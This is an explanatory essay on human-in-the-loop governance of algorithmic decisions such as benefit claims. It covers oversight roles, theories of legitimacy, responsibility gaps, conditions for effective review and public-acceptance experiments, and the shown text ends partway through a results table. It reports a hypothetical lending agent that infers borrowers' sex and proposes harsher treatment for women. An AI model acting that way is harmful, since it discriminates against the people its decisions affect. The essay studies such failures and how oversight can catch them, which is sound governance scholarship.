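# Human-in-the-loop governance of algorithmic decision-making: when decentralised algorithmic decisions remain legitimate

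## What it means to have a human in or on the loop

Human-in-the-loop governance is the practice of keeping a person involved when an algorithm makes or shapes decisions about people. The algorithm may be a statistical model trained on past cases or a set of rules applied by a computer. Governments use such systems to assess benefit claims, banks to grant credit, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and hospitals to suggest diagnoses. When critics object that a machine should not decide such matters, the usual answer is that a human remains involved. The strength of that answer depends on the stage at which the person is involved and what their role is.

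Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, for review. It says that staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A month earlier, the department told Parliament in a written answer that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). South Africa relied more heavily on automation when it launched a relief grant in 2020, using an automated system to vet applicants' eligibility. The High Court later found that system unconstitutional, and the government has appealed. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley discusses the ruling in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

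The phrase "human in the loop" is older than any of these systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, where the person is there to prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the person supplies feedback for further training. In the 1960s and 1970s, however, designers of decision software such as MYCIN and DENDRAL tried to capture expert knowledge in rules that could run without supervision. *Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) recounts how designers returned to human involvement after some conspicuous failures, including racially biased predictions from COMPAS, an American tool for estimating reoffending.

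### From a claim to an appeal

A hypothetical benefits office with a fairly typical claims process receives 10,000 claims a month. An algorithm assesses every claim and decides 5 per cent of them, or 500, wrongly, refusing some people who qualify and paying others who do not.

A woman applies for benefits after losing her job. The office's computer collects her declared income, her tax records and her rent. A model uses these data to compute a score, the estimated probability that she does not qualify. If the score is above a certain threshold, a rule generates a recommendation to refuse the claim. The next step is the decision to adopt the recommendation, followed by a letter telling her that she will get no money. If she disagrees, she can appeal, and somebody looks at the claim again.

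Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide this path into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution because different people are accountable for each step. The owner of the model is accountable for the accuracy and fairness of the prediction, and whoever set the system's objective is accountable for the grounds of the recommendation. Whoever adopts the recommendation is accountable for using judgement rather than accepting it automatically. The organisation is accountable for whether it has the authority to act and whether it can undo the result.

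By the time a clerk sees the word "refuse", though, other people have already chosen which data count and where the threshold lies. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, makes this point in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). If the clerk accepts the recommendation mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, which some researchers call "quasi-automation".

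There are four places where a person can stand in relation to the decision.

| Position | What the person does | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Must act before each decision takes effect | No letter goes out until a clerk approves it |
| On the loop | Monitors while the system decides by itself, and can step in | Letters go out automatically; a supervisor watches a screen and can stop one |
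| Over the loop | Sets the system's aims and limits and reviews its overall results, not single cases | A manager chooses the threshold and studies the refusal rate every quarter |
| Out of the loop | Has no part in the decision and no means of overriding it | Letters go out with nobody watching; a person first sees the claim on appeal |

Usage varies. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, which Singapore's data protection regulator (PDPC) issued in 2020, uses "over the loop" and "on the loop" for the same thing: a supervisor who can take control when something unexpected happens, like a driver who changes the route on a satellite navigation system. The terms are worth keeping apart because the roles fail in different ways. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that a person in the loop tends to start approving decisions without judging them when volume is high, that a monitor's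 vigilance declines over time, and that a reviewer of overall results sees harm to an individual late.

Many systems combine these positions through escalation, in which the automated system passes a case to a person. EDPS gives the example of a welfare claim in which the income records contradict what the claimant declared. A well-designed system would pass that claim to an official. But a system can register high uncertainty about a case and still decide it, unless its designers have built in a mechanism for escalating it.

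### Gates and switches

The spatial metaphors "in the loop" and "on the loop" leave it unclear who can do what. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the two positions by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. Baum and Laux call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override one. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch.

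Suppose one office holds each refusal until a clerk approves it, while another sends each refusal at five o'clock unless a clerk stops it. If every clerk is off sick, refusals stop at the first office but continue at the second. Baum and Laux see approval and veto as different in kind, whereas an influential scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 puts them on neighbouring steps, as if veto were just slightly more automated.

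It also matters whether the person can intervene before the decision takes effect, however long ago the system made it. A supervisor who checks the week's refusals on Friday, before the office posts them, can still correct a wrong refusal. A supervisor who reads the log after the letters have gone out can only improve later decisions. A manager who sets limits in advance restricts what the system may decide at all. Baum and Laux count all three as forms of the corrective role. The second supervisor and the manager, who cannot correct the decision on a current claim, are "over the loop" in the table.

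One person can also have different roles in different parts of a system. In Baum and Laux's example, a driver must confirm each lane change (in the loop) and may override the car's choice of route (on the loop), but cannot correct emergency braking as it happens. Saying that a human is in the loop therefore means little without specifying the decision. In the British trial, staff decide what happens to a claim under review, but this leaves open who, if anyone, selects claims for review. That selection matters because a review is itself a burden on the claimant.

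A clerk who must click "approve" before any refusal takes effect is by definition in the loop, even if she clicks without thinking. That does not make her an overseer, a term Baum and Laux reserve for someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared to monitor the system and who can intervene to reduce its risks substantially. If the clerk loses access to the evidence, or has only twenty seconds per file, she no longer fits that description, even though her formal role is the same. They conclude that a capable supervisor on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory approver in it. This matters legally because the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, not merely a person's presence.

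Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person may combine, such as a radiologist who overrides a wrong reading and also reports the pattern of errors to the people supervising the whole system. Baum and Laux accept this but are more wary of it. Working inside the process makes people familiar with it but reduces their critical distance somewhat, so Baum and Laux want a second, independent overseer at a higher level wherever a front-line worker has to fill both roles. They also concede that there is no settled measure of "safe enough". Their scheme can establish where a person stands in relation to the loop, but evidence is needed to show whether the person does any good there.

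Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, accept the loop metaphor in some settings but object to it for the decision systems now in use. In robotics, information travels in a real loop from sensors to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine's moving parts. A decision about a benefit has no such return path, since information comes in from many sources and a letter goes out to the claimant. Everyday speech adds to the confusion, because keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed, usually without expecting them to act. An agency can therefore say that a human is in the loop and let its audience assume that the person has control when they are only being informed. This is a fair complaint about the slogan, but it does less to weaken the distinction between gates and switches, which doesn't depend on the word "loop".

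### Decisions that no single office takes

The imaginary office described so far handles every step itself. More often, a ministry writes the eligibility rule, a contractor builds the model, and dozens of local offices apply it. Decisions are decentralised when they are spread over many systems, offices or software agents and no single body makes them all. A ministry may still keep tight control of the rule, including its threshold, even when no official follows a claim from beginning to end.

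Two of the parties defined in the AI Act are the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. Baum and Laux picture the deployer's work of configuring, running and inspecting the system as a small cycle inside the longer period in which the provider remains responsible for design and updates. A local manager who notices a fault may therefore be able to fix a case or change a setting but still have to wait for someone else to repair the model.

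Distance can also prevent people from using powers they formally hold. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to override the algorithm, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

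AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps without instructions for each, divide a decision even further. One component may plan, another execute and a third evaluate, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that communication between them can obscure critical information before any person sees an output. When several agents share a task, errors can arise simply because one fails to share or request necessary information. Having a person approve every step would not solve the problem, because agents already request permission so often that users stop paying close attention to what they approve, and Darapaneni and colleagues regard approval of each action on a long task as impossible by construction.

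Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an invented lender. Its agent proposes which borrowers to pursue for payment and which accounts to freeze, and a human reviews about three hundred proposals a day. The agent is not told the borrowers' sex but infers it from their names, and at equal risk it proposes harsher treatment for those it classifies as women. This bias arises in the agent's recommendations and shows up when thousands of accounts are compared, but the reviewer sees the recommendations afterwards, one account at a time. They hold the lender, not the reviewer, responsible for the result.

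### What the person is there to do

Policymakers who require a human in the loop seldom explain what the human is for, which makes it impossible to judge whether the arrangement works. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine possible roles. The most obvious is correcting plain mistakes, bias, and decisions where a general rule misses unusual circumstances. A person may also be there to take over when the system breaks down. A person can give reasons for a decision, which complex models often cannot do satisfactorily, and reasons bear on legitimacy, the right to make a decision that others have reason to accept. Some people hold that human dignity requires a human decision-maker, or at least one who will listen to the affected person. A human may also be needed to bear responsibility for the decision. Finally, the human may slow the system down, link it to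 its users, preserve employment, or serve as proof that something has been done about the risks of automation.

Michigan's unemployment agency shows how poorly the first of these jobs can be done. Its MIDAS system flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they failed to reply. An audit later found that 93 per cent of these fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44 per cent of the findings in which a human reviewer had taken part. The two figures come from different cases, so the gap does not measure exactly what the reviewers contributed, but many false accusations remained even with human review.

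A person can bear responsibility without having control. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The destroyer's new navigation system had let steering control pass between stations, with a notice in type so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, while nobody who developed or deployed the technology faced any known consequences. Crootof and colleagues call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher M. C. Elish. Such a person absorbs the blame and so shields the system and the more distant people who designed, bought or installed it.

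Of the jobs a human in the loop can do, reassuring the public is the easiest to do badly without anyone noticing. Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, when someone mentions a human to make a system look safe but the human has no evident effect on its decisions.

One person often holds several of these jobs, but doing one well does not guarantee doing the others well. Suppose the benefits office hires a clerk to approve every decision, and she approves them all. The office can truthfully tell reporters that a human signs off each claim, and it can name someone when something goes wrong, but the 500 errors remain. If she interviews every claimant without being able to change the outcome, people at least get a hearing, but the office still makes the same 500 errors. An analyst who repairs the fault in the model might prevent most of next month's mistakes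 without speaking to a claimant, but the people the office wrongly refused this month would still have to appeal.

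## When a decision shared by a person and an algorithm is legitimate

If the benefits office eliminated all 500 of its monthly errors, it would decide every claim correctly, but this would not show that it had the right to decide them. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) illustrates the difference with a friend who is careless with money. You may be a better investor than she is and care about her wellbeing, but neither entitles you to run her finances.

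Legitimacy in this sense concerns who may hold power, whereas accuracy, fairness and efficiency concern how the holder uses it. Stone and Mittelstadt complain that writers on automated decisions often treat these qualities as if they gave someone the right to hold power. The legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, for instance, argue that agencies weaken their claim to authority when officials do not understand their software and the software makes many mistakes. If that were the whole problem, a contractor could gain the right to govern by correcting errors in its software.

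Other writers equate legitimacy with perceived legitimacy, which is how far people say a decision or decision-maker is legitimate. But people can be wrong, as they were about Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt think such mistakes are especially likely with automated systems, because people stop questioning institutions they deal with every day, computed scores look objective, and companies keep their methods secret. They still see a use for public opinion, since organisations that depend on public support have to respond when they lose it.

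The line between who holds power and how they use it is less sharp than the example of the friend suggests. A legislature can attach conditions to the power it grants. If the law lets an office refuse claims only after a fair assessment, an unfair refusal exceeds the office's authority, and Stone and Mittelstadt agree that this makes it illegitimate. Many public powers carry such conditions, so accuracy and fairness often affect legitimacy, but only because someone entitled to grant the power made them conditions. A decision can also be justified even though the decision-maker had no right to make it. South Africa's apartheid government was illegitimate, but that was no reason for it to stop enforcing the law against murder.

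Stone and Mittelstadt argue that automating a decision raises a new question of legitimacy when it brings in a new party or changes what an existing one can do. A bank that may lawfully set the terms of its loans does not need new permission to calculate them by machine. But Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, gained an influence over pretrial detention that had previously belonged to the state. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has objected that AI creates no new demand for legitimacy when the system it joins is already coercive. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the amount of coercion does not matter if a different party now has power over the defendant. In the benefits office, a contractor that decides how the model treats missing rent records affects thousands of claims, and it keeps that power even with a clerk at the end of the process.

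### Consent, public reasons and votes

Philosophers have mostly asked what gives a state its right to rule, and Stone and Mittelstadt test three of their answers on automated decisions. One answer is consent. If a person freely hands over some control of her life, the resulting power extends her freedom instead of limiting it. But her consent counts only if she knows what she is agreeing to and has a reasonable alternative.

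The woman who claimed benefits after losing her job probably meets neither condition. She may not know that a model scored her, and no other office will pay her. Stone and Mittelstadt add that poor and marginalised people have the fewest alternatives, so a system that relied on consent would fail most often for them. They think consent can work for services that people can reasonably do without.

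A human reviewer helps with consent only if she gives the claimant a choice. Choosing the algorithm would be closer to voluntary if the office also offered a human assessment that took no longer and applied the same standard. A clerk who approves the model's output afterwards does not give the claimant that choice. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the system and neglects whether the affected person can understand, question and reshape the decision. Ji writes mainly about life-changing choices such as careers, where people may have plenty of options but little say in how a system framed them, though an "I agree" box on a benefit form has a similar defect.

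The second answer comes from John Rawls. Because reasonable people disagree about morality and religion, he argued, power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Those who defend the essentials must therefore use "public reasons", which draw on common sense, uncontroversial science and shared political values such as equal basic rights. Reuben Binns has proposed that people who use algorithms to make decisions should also have to justify those decisions with public reasons.

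But public reasons are often not enough to settle the details. If the manager lowers the threshold for refusing a claim, the office pays fewer people who do not qualify but refuses more people who do. Two citizens who both believe in equal rights can reasonably disagree about how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to prevent one wrongful payment. Stone and Mittelstadt give a similar example from criminal justice, where a court that uses predictions of reoffending must weigh the harm of detaining people who would not have reoffended against the harm of releasing people who do. They expect public reasons to settle more where a system has become part of the basic structure of society, or where everyone it affects already has much in common, as members of one profession might.

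A reviewer can improve matters by giving the claimant a reason she can examine, such as a mismatch between her declared income and her employer's records, instead of just a score. But the reviewer cannot give a public reason for the threshold if nobody has one. If reviewers depart from the threshold whenever they personally think applying it would be unfair, the result will depend on who reviews the file.

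Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about democratic authorisation. On this view, power is a problem because some people decide for others, and democracy reduces that inequality by giving everyone equal influence over collective decisions. Drawing on the philosopher Niko Kolodny, they argue that representatives can act for voters who choose them, judge their policies and can contest their decisions, so there is no need for a referendum on every model. Voters do not need to understand the software either. Parliaments authorise insurance companies and forbid them to discriminate but let them set individual premiums, and Stone and Mittelstadt think legislatures and regulators could limit automated systems in the same way.

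On the democratic account of legitimacy, an official who reviews an algorithm's recommendations under a power that the legislature gave her connects each refusal to people whom voters can remove. If she approves every recommendation without judging it, that connection is only formal, and whoever built the model and chose the threshold effectively makes the decision. That may be a contractor whom no legislature authorised to choose the threshold. But if a legislature authorises fully automated decisions and sets out how people may challenge them, the democratic account does not make those decisions illegitimate merely because no official reviewed them.

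No democracy achieves the ideal of equal influence, and people who depend on benefits are unlikely to have their full share. Stone and Mittelstadt accept this and conclude that a procedure is less legitimate the further it falls short of that ideal. They do not say at what point it stops being legitimate. They also concede that democratic control does not guarantee fairer results, so a properly authorised system could still treat claimants badly.

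### Rule by algorithm

Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, argues that a system's legitimacy can be damaged simply because nobody can follow how it works, even if it has all the authorisation it needs. He defines "algocracy" as governance in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. Danaher judges procedures both by their results and by how they treat people. By this standard, a court would not be legitimate if it tortured witnesses to reach accurate verdicts, or if it treated everybody with respect but reached terrible ones.

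Danaher argues that growing reliance on algorithmic systems threatens the legitimacy of public procedures. Legitimate procedures must let people participate in them and understand them, and this reliance makes both harder. His example is an Amazon warehouse, where an algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, so unrelated products sit side by side. The workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything without directions from the computer. He fears that a series of sensible-looking improvements could leave public administration in the same position.

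Danaher thinks legitimacy requires that citizens be able to scrutinise the factors an algorithm uses, though they need not follow every technical detail. If a system flags likely tax evaders, for example, it is not enough for citizens to know that it does this. Scrutiny is difficult because companies protect trade secrets and governments worry that people will game a system they understand. Many models also learn their own rules from data, and each new algorithm is usually built on older ones, so the output comes from the interaction of them all.

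Danaher doubts that having a person review the output solves the problem. If the model's reasoning is beyond human understanding, the reviewer cannot assess it. If only experts can understand it, claimants and even judges must take the experts' word for it. Danaher calls this "epistocracy", or rule by those who know more, and regards it as another threat to legitimacy. He also considers giving each citizen a personal AI assistant to explain official decisions, an idea that was more speculative in 2016 than it is now. His objection, which still applies, is that a citizen who relies on software designed by someone else is deferring to another system she cannot check.

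Danaher does not conclude that governments should dismantle these systems, because the loss of participation has to be weighed against their possible benefits. They may catch tax evaders whom overstretched officials would miss, and a carefully built system might be less prejudiced than the officials.

The first premise sets a high standard for any government. Most citizens could not explain how their tax office selects people for audit, even when humans make every selection, and an experienced official may be unable to explain a hunch. Danaher admits that deference to experts is already part of public life, but replies that society should overcome it if it can. That is a reasonable ambition, but it means that an office using an algorithm should be compared with the same office before it adopted the algorithm. The second premise depends on the kind of algorithm. A published formula that adds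 up income and subtracts rent may be easier to understand and challenge than a clerk's discretion. The argument is strongest against learned models that replace a process people could follow.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher oversimplifies the role of opacity. In Volkov's view, opacity makes government illegitimate only because opaque government goes on to violate rulers' obligations and the public's rights. A minister who decides in secret, for example, might breach a duty to give reasons. But an algorithm does not seem to be subject to such duties in the relevant sense, so Volkov argues that standards designed for human rulers apply with somewhat less force to algorithmic ones, and that critics will need new arguments.

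This conclusion is about algorithms that govern, and it does not transfer easily to an office that uses an algorithm. The benefits office is run by people, and if they owe a claimant reasons for a refusal, they still owe them after buying software that cannot supply any. Volkov's account gives a fairly precise test for a shared decision, which is to list what the office owes the claimant and check whether the algorithm's opacity prevents the office from providing it. The office may be able to meet its obligations if a reviewer can explain the refusal and change it, but not if the reviewer can only read out the score.

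Some of those duties are to the public as a whole. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it if necessary, as summarised in MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk criticises both the publication of technical details and the "counterfactual" explanation, which tells a claimant what would have had to be different for her to succeed. Pamuk argues that both promise to empower people but leave them dependent, and that explanations should help the public scrutinise those in power. Telling a woman that she would have qualified with £40 less income may help her with her next claim, but it does not help her fellow citizens judge whether the limit is defensible.

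### When nobody is responsible, or the wrong person is

Suppose the model refuses the woman's claim because of a pattern that nobody at the office or the contractor knew it had learned from old cases. Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that this rule fails for machines that learn, because the people who build and run them cannot predict their behaviour and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. Society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face harms for which no one can fairly be held responsible.

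His argument is stronger for single decisions than for patterns. Nobody could have predicted that the model would refuse a particular claim. But a manager who has seen the error rate in tests knows roughly how many errors to expect each month. The manager can decide whether to launch the system and how to correct mistakes, and can fairly be held responsible for those decisions. A gap in responsibility remains where no reasonable test would have revealed the fault.

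Organisations can also muddle responsibility when their algorithms are predictable. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) point out in *Computer Says No* that staff who make decisions with algorithmic support usually keep final responsibility for them but had no say in whether to adopt the system. Their managers expect them to work faster while also checking suggestions they may only partly understand. Adensamer and colleagues contrast "retail bias", the prejudice of an individual official, with "wholesale bias", which an algorithm applies to everyone it assesses. Making each official responsible for her own files is a sensible response to retail bias, but wholesale bias requires someone to be responsible for the system. The researchers developed guidelines and a digital tool, Vera, to help employers and works councils find "responsibility vacuums" before a system comes into use.

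In a moral crumple zone, by contrast, someone does take the blame, as the captain of the USS John S. McCain did. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives another example. In March 2018 an Uber car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian, the first recorded death of its kind. The Uber employee in the driver's seat was supposed to hover over the wheel and brake without touching them, because contact would switch off the self-driving mode.

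The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact. Its designers had not programmed it to recognise jaywalkers, and it spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying the pedestrian as, among other things, a vehicle and a bicycle. It warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react. The employee faced both criminal and civil liability, while the law did not hold Uber accountable.

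The Uber employee was not blameless, having looked down for about six seconds, allegedly at a phone. But the way the blame was divided looks unjust, because Uber had a poor safety culture and had created a job in which an ordinary person's attention was bound to wander. Moral crumple zones and responsibility gaps can occur together, because an organisation that has found someone to blame has less reason to ask whether anybody had control.

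### Control without a hand on the switch

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for the sort of control meant to prevent such gaps. Under the "tracking" condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under the "tracing" condition, it must always be possible to trace an outcome to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person must have a proper moral understanding of what the system does, according to the paper's wording as quoted in *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study of physicians.

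Tracking, as described in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, is the extent to which a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons and goals. For example, a claimant's assessment should change if she loses her job but not if she changes her surname. Engineers usually think of control differently, as a causal link between an operator and a machine. A clerk who must click "approve" has a causal link to every decision, but if she approves everything, she does not make the decisions any more responsive to reasons.

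The tracing condition comes from philosophical work on moral responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when the car crashes but is still responsible because they chose to drink. Similarly, a manager who understood a model's weaknesses and launched it anyway can be responsible for a refusal it issued overnight. An office could therefore meet both conditions without anyone reviewing individual claims, and having staff review them does not guarantee that it meets either. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that adding a person is particularly unlikely to be enough when the system works at a speed and scale far beyond human abilities.

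The tracking condition is weak because it leaves open what counts as "relevant". A ministry may want to save money while a caseworker wants to help people in difficulty, and these aims call for different thresholds. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven acknowledge that people can accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a given system meets it, because they disagree about which norms the system should follow. Someone has to choose those norms, which again raises the question of who has the right to choose. A system could track the ministry's reasons perfectly even if the law gave the ministry no power to act on them.

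### A reviewer with two minutes per file

Where an office does rely on a reviewer, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to check whether she is in a position to do the job. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they argue that a person is effective at it if and only if she meets four requirements:

- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
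- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what she could do about it.
- Self-control: she can decide on any available course of action and follow it through.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to do what her role requires, which here means reducing risks while giving due weight to other interests.

A reviewer at the benefits office who had to clear 200 claims in a seven-hour day would have about two minutes for each. At the office's usual error rate, ten of the 200 recommendations would be wrong.

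The override button on her screen gives her causal power only if pressing it can change the decision in time. Suppose an override takes effect only when a supervisor confirms it, and the supervisor's queue is so long that the refusal letter goes out first. Sterz and colleagues would call this button a "pseudo-option". An override that works but requires an hour of paperwork is a real option, though an unattractive one. The paperwork leaves her causal power intact but can make her less willing to use it.

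In two minutes she can read the score and the summary, but probably not the payslips that would show the summary is wrong. Sterz and colleagues also warn that people who see a high score notice the evidence that fits it. They suggest that reviewers could form their own view before seeing the score, but this reviewer does not have time to do that.

By the middle of the afternoon she is tired, and she finds herself on the next file without remembering the last one. This is a failure of self-control in Sterz and colleagues' sense. Their example is a person supervising a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Willpower does little to prevent such lapses when the design of the job causes them.

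The reviewer may still mean well, but her manager measures her by the number of claims she clears, and she has to file a report whenever she disagrees with the model. Sterz and colleagues note that accountability usually makes people more careful but can also discourage an override if the person expects to have trouble justifying it. The reviewer's roles conflict because she has to meet a target and also protect claimants, and her appraisal covers only the target.

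The requirements also show who should answer for the ten errors. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. If the reviewer lacked any of them for a particular claim, she was not responsible for missing the mistake. The manager who set the quota may well have had all three, since he could have changed it, knew its effects and was free to act. Sterz and colleagues' definition also allows several people to be responsible for the same risk.

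This verdict seems right for a reviewer whose employer overloaded her, but it needs to be supplemented with the idea of tracing. A reviewer who had stayed up all night playing games would also lack self-control the next day, but few people would excuse her, because she caused her own incapacity. Sterz and colleagues also leave "sufficient" power and knowledge deliberately vague because different jobs require different amounts, so an office could declare its reviewers effective by setting the standard low. Even with an excellent reviewer, the office's right to use the system would still depend on who authorised it.

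### Stopping, choosing and being consulted

The reviewer's causal power depends partly on when the system consults her and what her answer can change. Chiodo and colleagues model the possibilities using "oracle machines", a concept from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. An oracle machine is an imaginary computer that can pause, send a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continue with the answer. In their model, the computer is the automated system and the oracle is the person, whom they do not assume to be always right.

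They count a question as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outcomes. Stopping the process does not count as an outcome. In the notation below, *x* is the claim, *m* is the machine's computation and *f* is the person's judgement.

| Arrangement | Result | Mathematical counterpart | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | *m*(*x*), or nothing if the person stops it | Total function | The clerk can let the refusal go out or halt it |
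| Endpoint action | *f*(*m*(*x*)) | Many-one reduction | The model prepares the file and the clerk chooses the outcome |
| Involved interaction | Depends on *x* and on the person's answers to a series of questions | Turing reduction | The model asks whether the job loss was voluntary, uses the answer, then asks about the rent, and so on |

Baum and Laux distinguish gates from switches by what happens if the person does nothing, while Chiodo and colleagues look at what the person can change. A clerk who must approve every letter is a gate, and so in the loop, but if she can only approve or halt, she is a trivial monitor in Chiodo and colleagues' terms. That label slightly understates her importance, since they also call the power to stop a machine a crucial safety role. In a benefits office, stopping always has consequences for the claimant, who is spared a wrong decision when the clerk halts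 a refusal but still has no money.

The mathematics also leaves out some practical matters. A machine that asks 20 yes-or-no questions could in theory replace them with a single choice at the end, from a list of all 2²⁰ (more than a million) combinations of answers. People can answer 20 questions but cannot read a million options, so the order and form of the questions matter even where the two designs are equivalent in theory.

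Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction for safety. Each question the machine asks shows the person something about what it is doing at that point, so the person faces several small black boxes instead of one large one. But responsibility becomes harder to assign. When a clerk makes one choice at the end, anyone can see what she contributed. After thirty exchanges, her answers have shaped the machine's later questions, which have shaped her later answers, and even a complete record may not show which step caused a mistake. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explaining outcomes and assigning responsibility unavoidable.

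The argument that responsibility is hard to trace rests on the length and entanglement of the chain of decisions rather than on a mathematical proof, and there are ways to loosen that entanglement. If the machine is deterministic, as the model assumes, an investigator could rerun a case with one answer changed and see whether the result changes. This would not always work, because a different answer might lead to questions the clerk never saw, but it would often narrow the search. The clear responsibility of the clerk who acts last can also be misleading, because being easy to identify makes her a convenient crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame for failures elsewhere in the system.

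Chiodo and colleagues recognise that danger and suggest a legal model for sharing the blame. In several British cases, workers developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after more than one employer had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could prove which employer's fibres had caused the disease, so the courts made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. The developer, the office and the clerk might similarly share liability for a wrong refusal. But a court would need some way to estimate each party's influence over the decision, which is harder to measure than exposure to asbestos.

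### Whom people blame

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) asked 1,153 participants across three studies how much they blamed an AI system, its developers and its users for a harmful decision. Participants decided for themselves what blame meant. They blamed both developers and users a lot, which suggests that ordinary people are willing to hold several parties responsible at once.

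The first study tested the idea that explanations help keep humans accountable. A simple explanation from the AI system did not change how much blame anyone received. When the explanation was plainly discriminatory, for instance because it cited gender or race, participants blamed the developers and users more but did not blame the machine more. Blame for developers depended largely on how unfair the decision seemed, while blame for users depended more on how harmful it seemed.

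Neither unfairness nor harm had much effect on how much participants blamed the machine. In a third study, the researchers tried to test whether people blame machines more when they seem more autonomous, but failed to change how autonomous participants thought the system was. They then analysed participants' written reasons and found that blame depended mainly on whether a person considered it appropriate to blame a machine at all.

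Lima and colleagues review earlier experiments that come closer to decisions shared by a person and a machine. People blamed autonomous systems more than systems that relied on human input. In a study of bail decisions, participants blamed AI and human decision-makers to a similar degree but gave the AI fewer duties for the future. In another early study, people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake, which seems at odds with the finding that simple explanations had no effect.

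None of this evidence is directly about a clerk who approves one wrong recommendation among two hundred. The "users" in the three studies are people or organisations that deploy a system, and they have more control over it than she does. The results also describe how people assign blame, which may differ from who deserves it. Participants who thought machines were unsuitable targets for blame did not blame them, while others blamed the machine as much as the humans, so two people who agree on the facts of a case may still disagree about whether the algorithm deserves any blame.

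## What the public accepts: experiments on human, automated and mixed decisions

An office needs people to accept its decisions. People who consider a decision legitimate are more willing to comply with it, even when it goes against them. This perceived legitimacy affects how well the office can do its work, though it does not give the office a right to decide.

Researchers often measure public acceptance with vignettes, short descriptions of invented decisions that people read and rate. They vary the details at random, adding a sentence about a human reviewer to only some vignettes, and compare the ratings. The difference shows how much that sentence changes people's ratings, but not whether a reviewer would improve the decisions, because no actual review takes place.

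### The value of naming an overseer

Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, asked Americans about five kinds of public decision: which potholes to repair, how to divide money among schools, where to send police patrols, which health services a patient receives under Medicare or Medicaid, and which prisoners to release on parole. One group of 294 people read about decisions made by a computer program, and another 305 people read about the same decisions made by "a group of individuals". Each person rated 30 vignettes, using a slider to show how far they agreed with the statement "This decision is legitimate". The slider ran from −100 to +100, but respondents did not see the numbers.

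Every vignette gave an error rate between 10 and 50 per cent and stated whether the data came from people's online browsing or had been collected for the purpose. The vignettes about a computer program ended by stating whether the organisation hired a professional to oversee the decision, notified citizens that a program makes the decision, or did neither.

| What respondents read about | Mean rating |
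|---|---|
| Algorithm with a human overseer | 8.94 |
| Algorithm with notice only | −3.86 |
| Human decision | −8.72 |
| Algorithm with neither | −26.39 |

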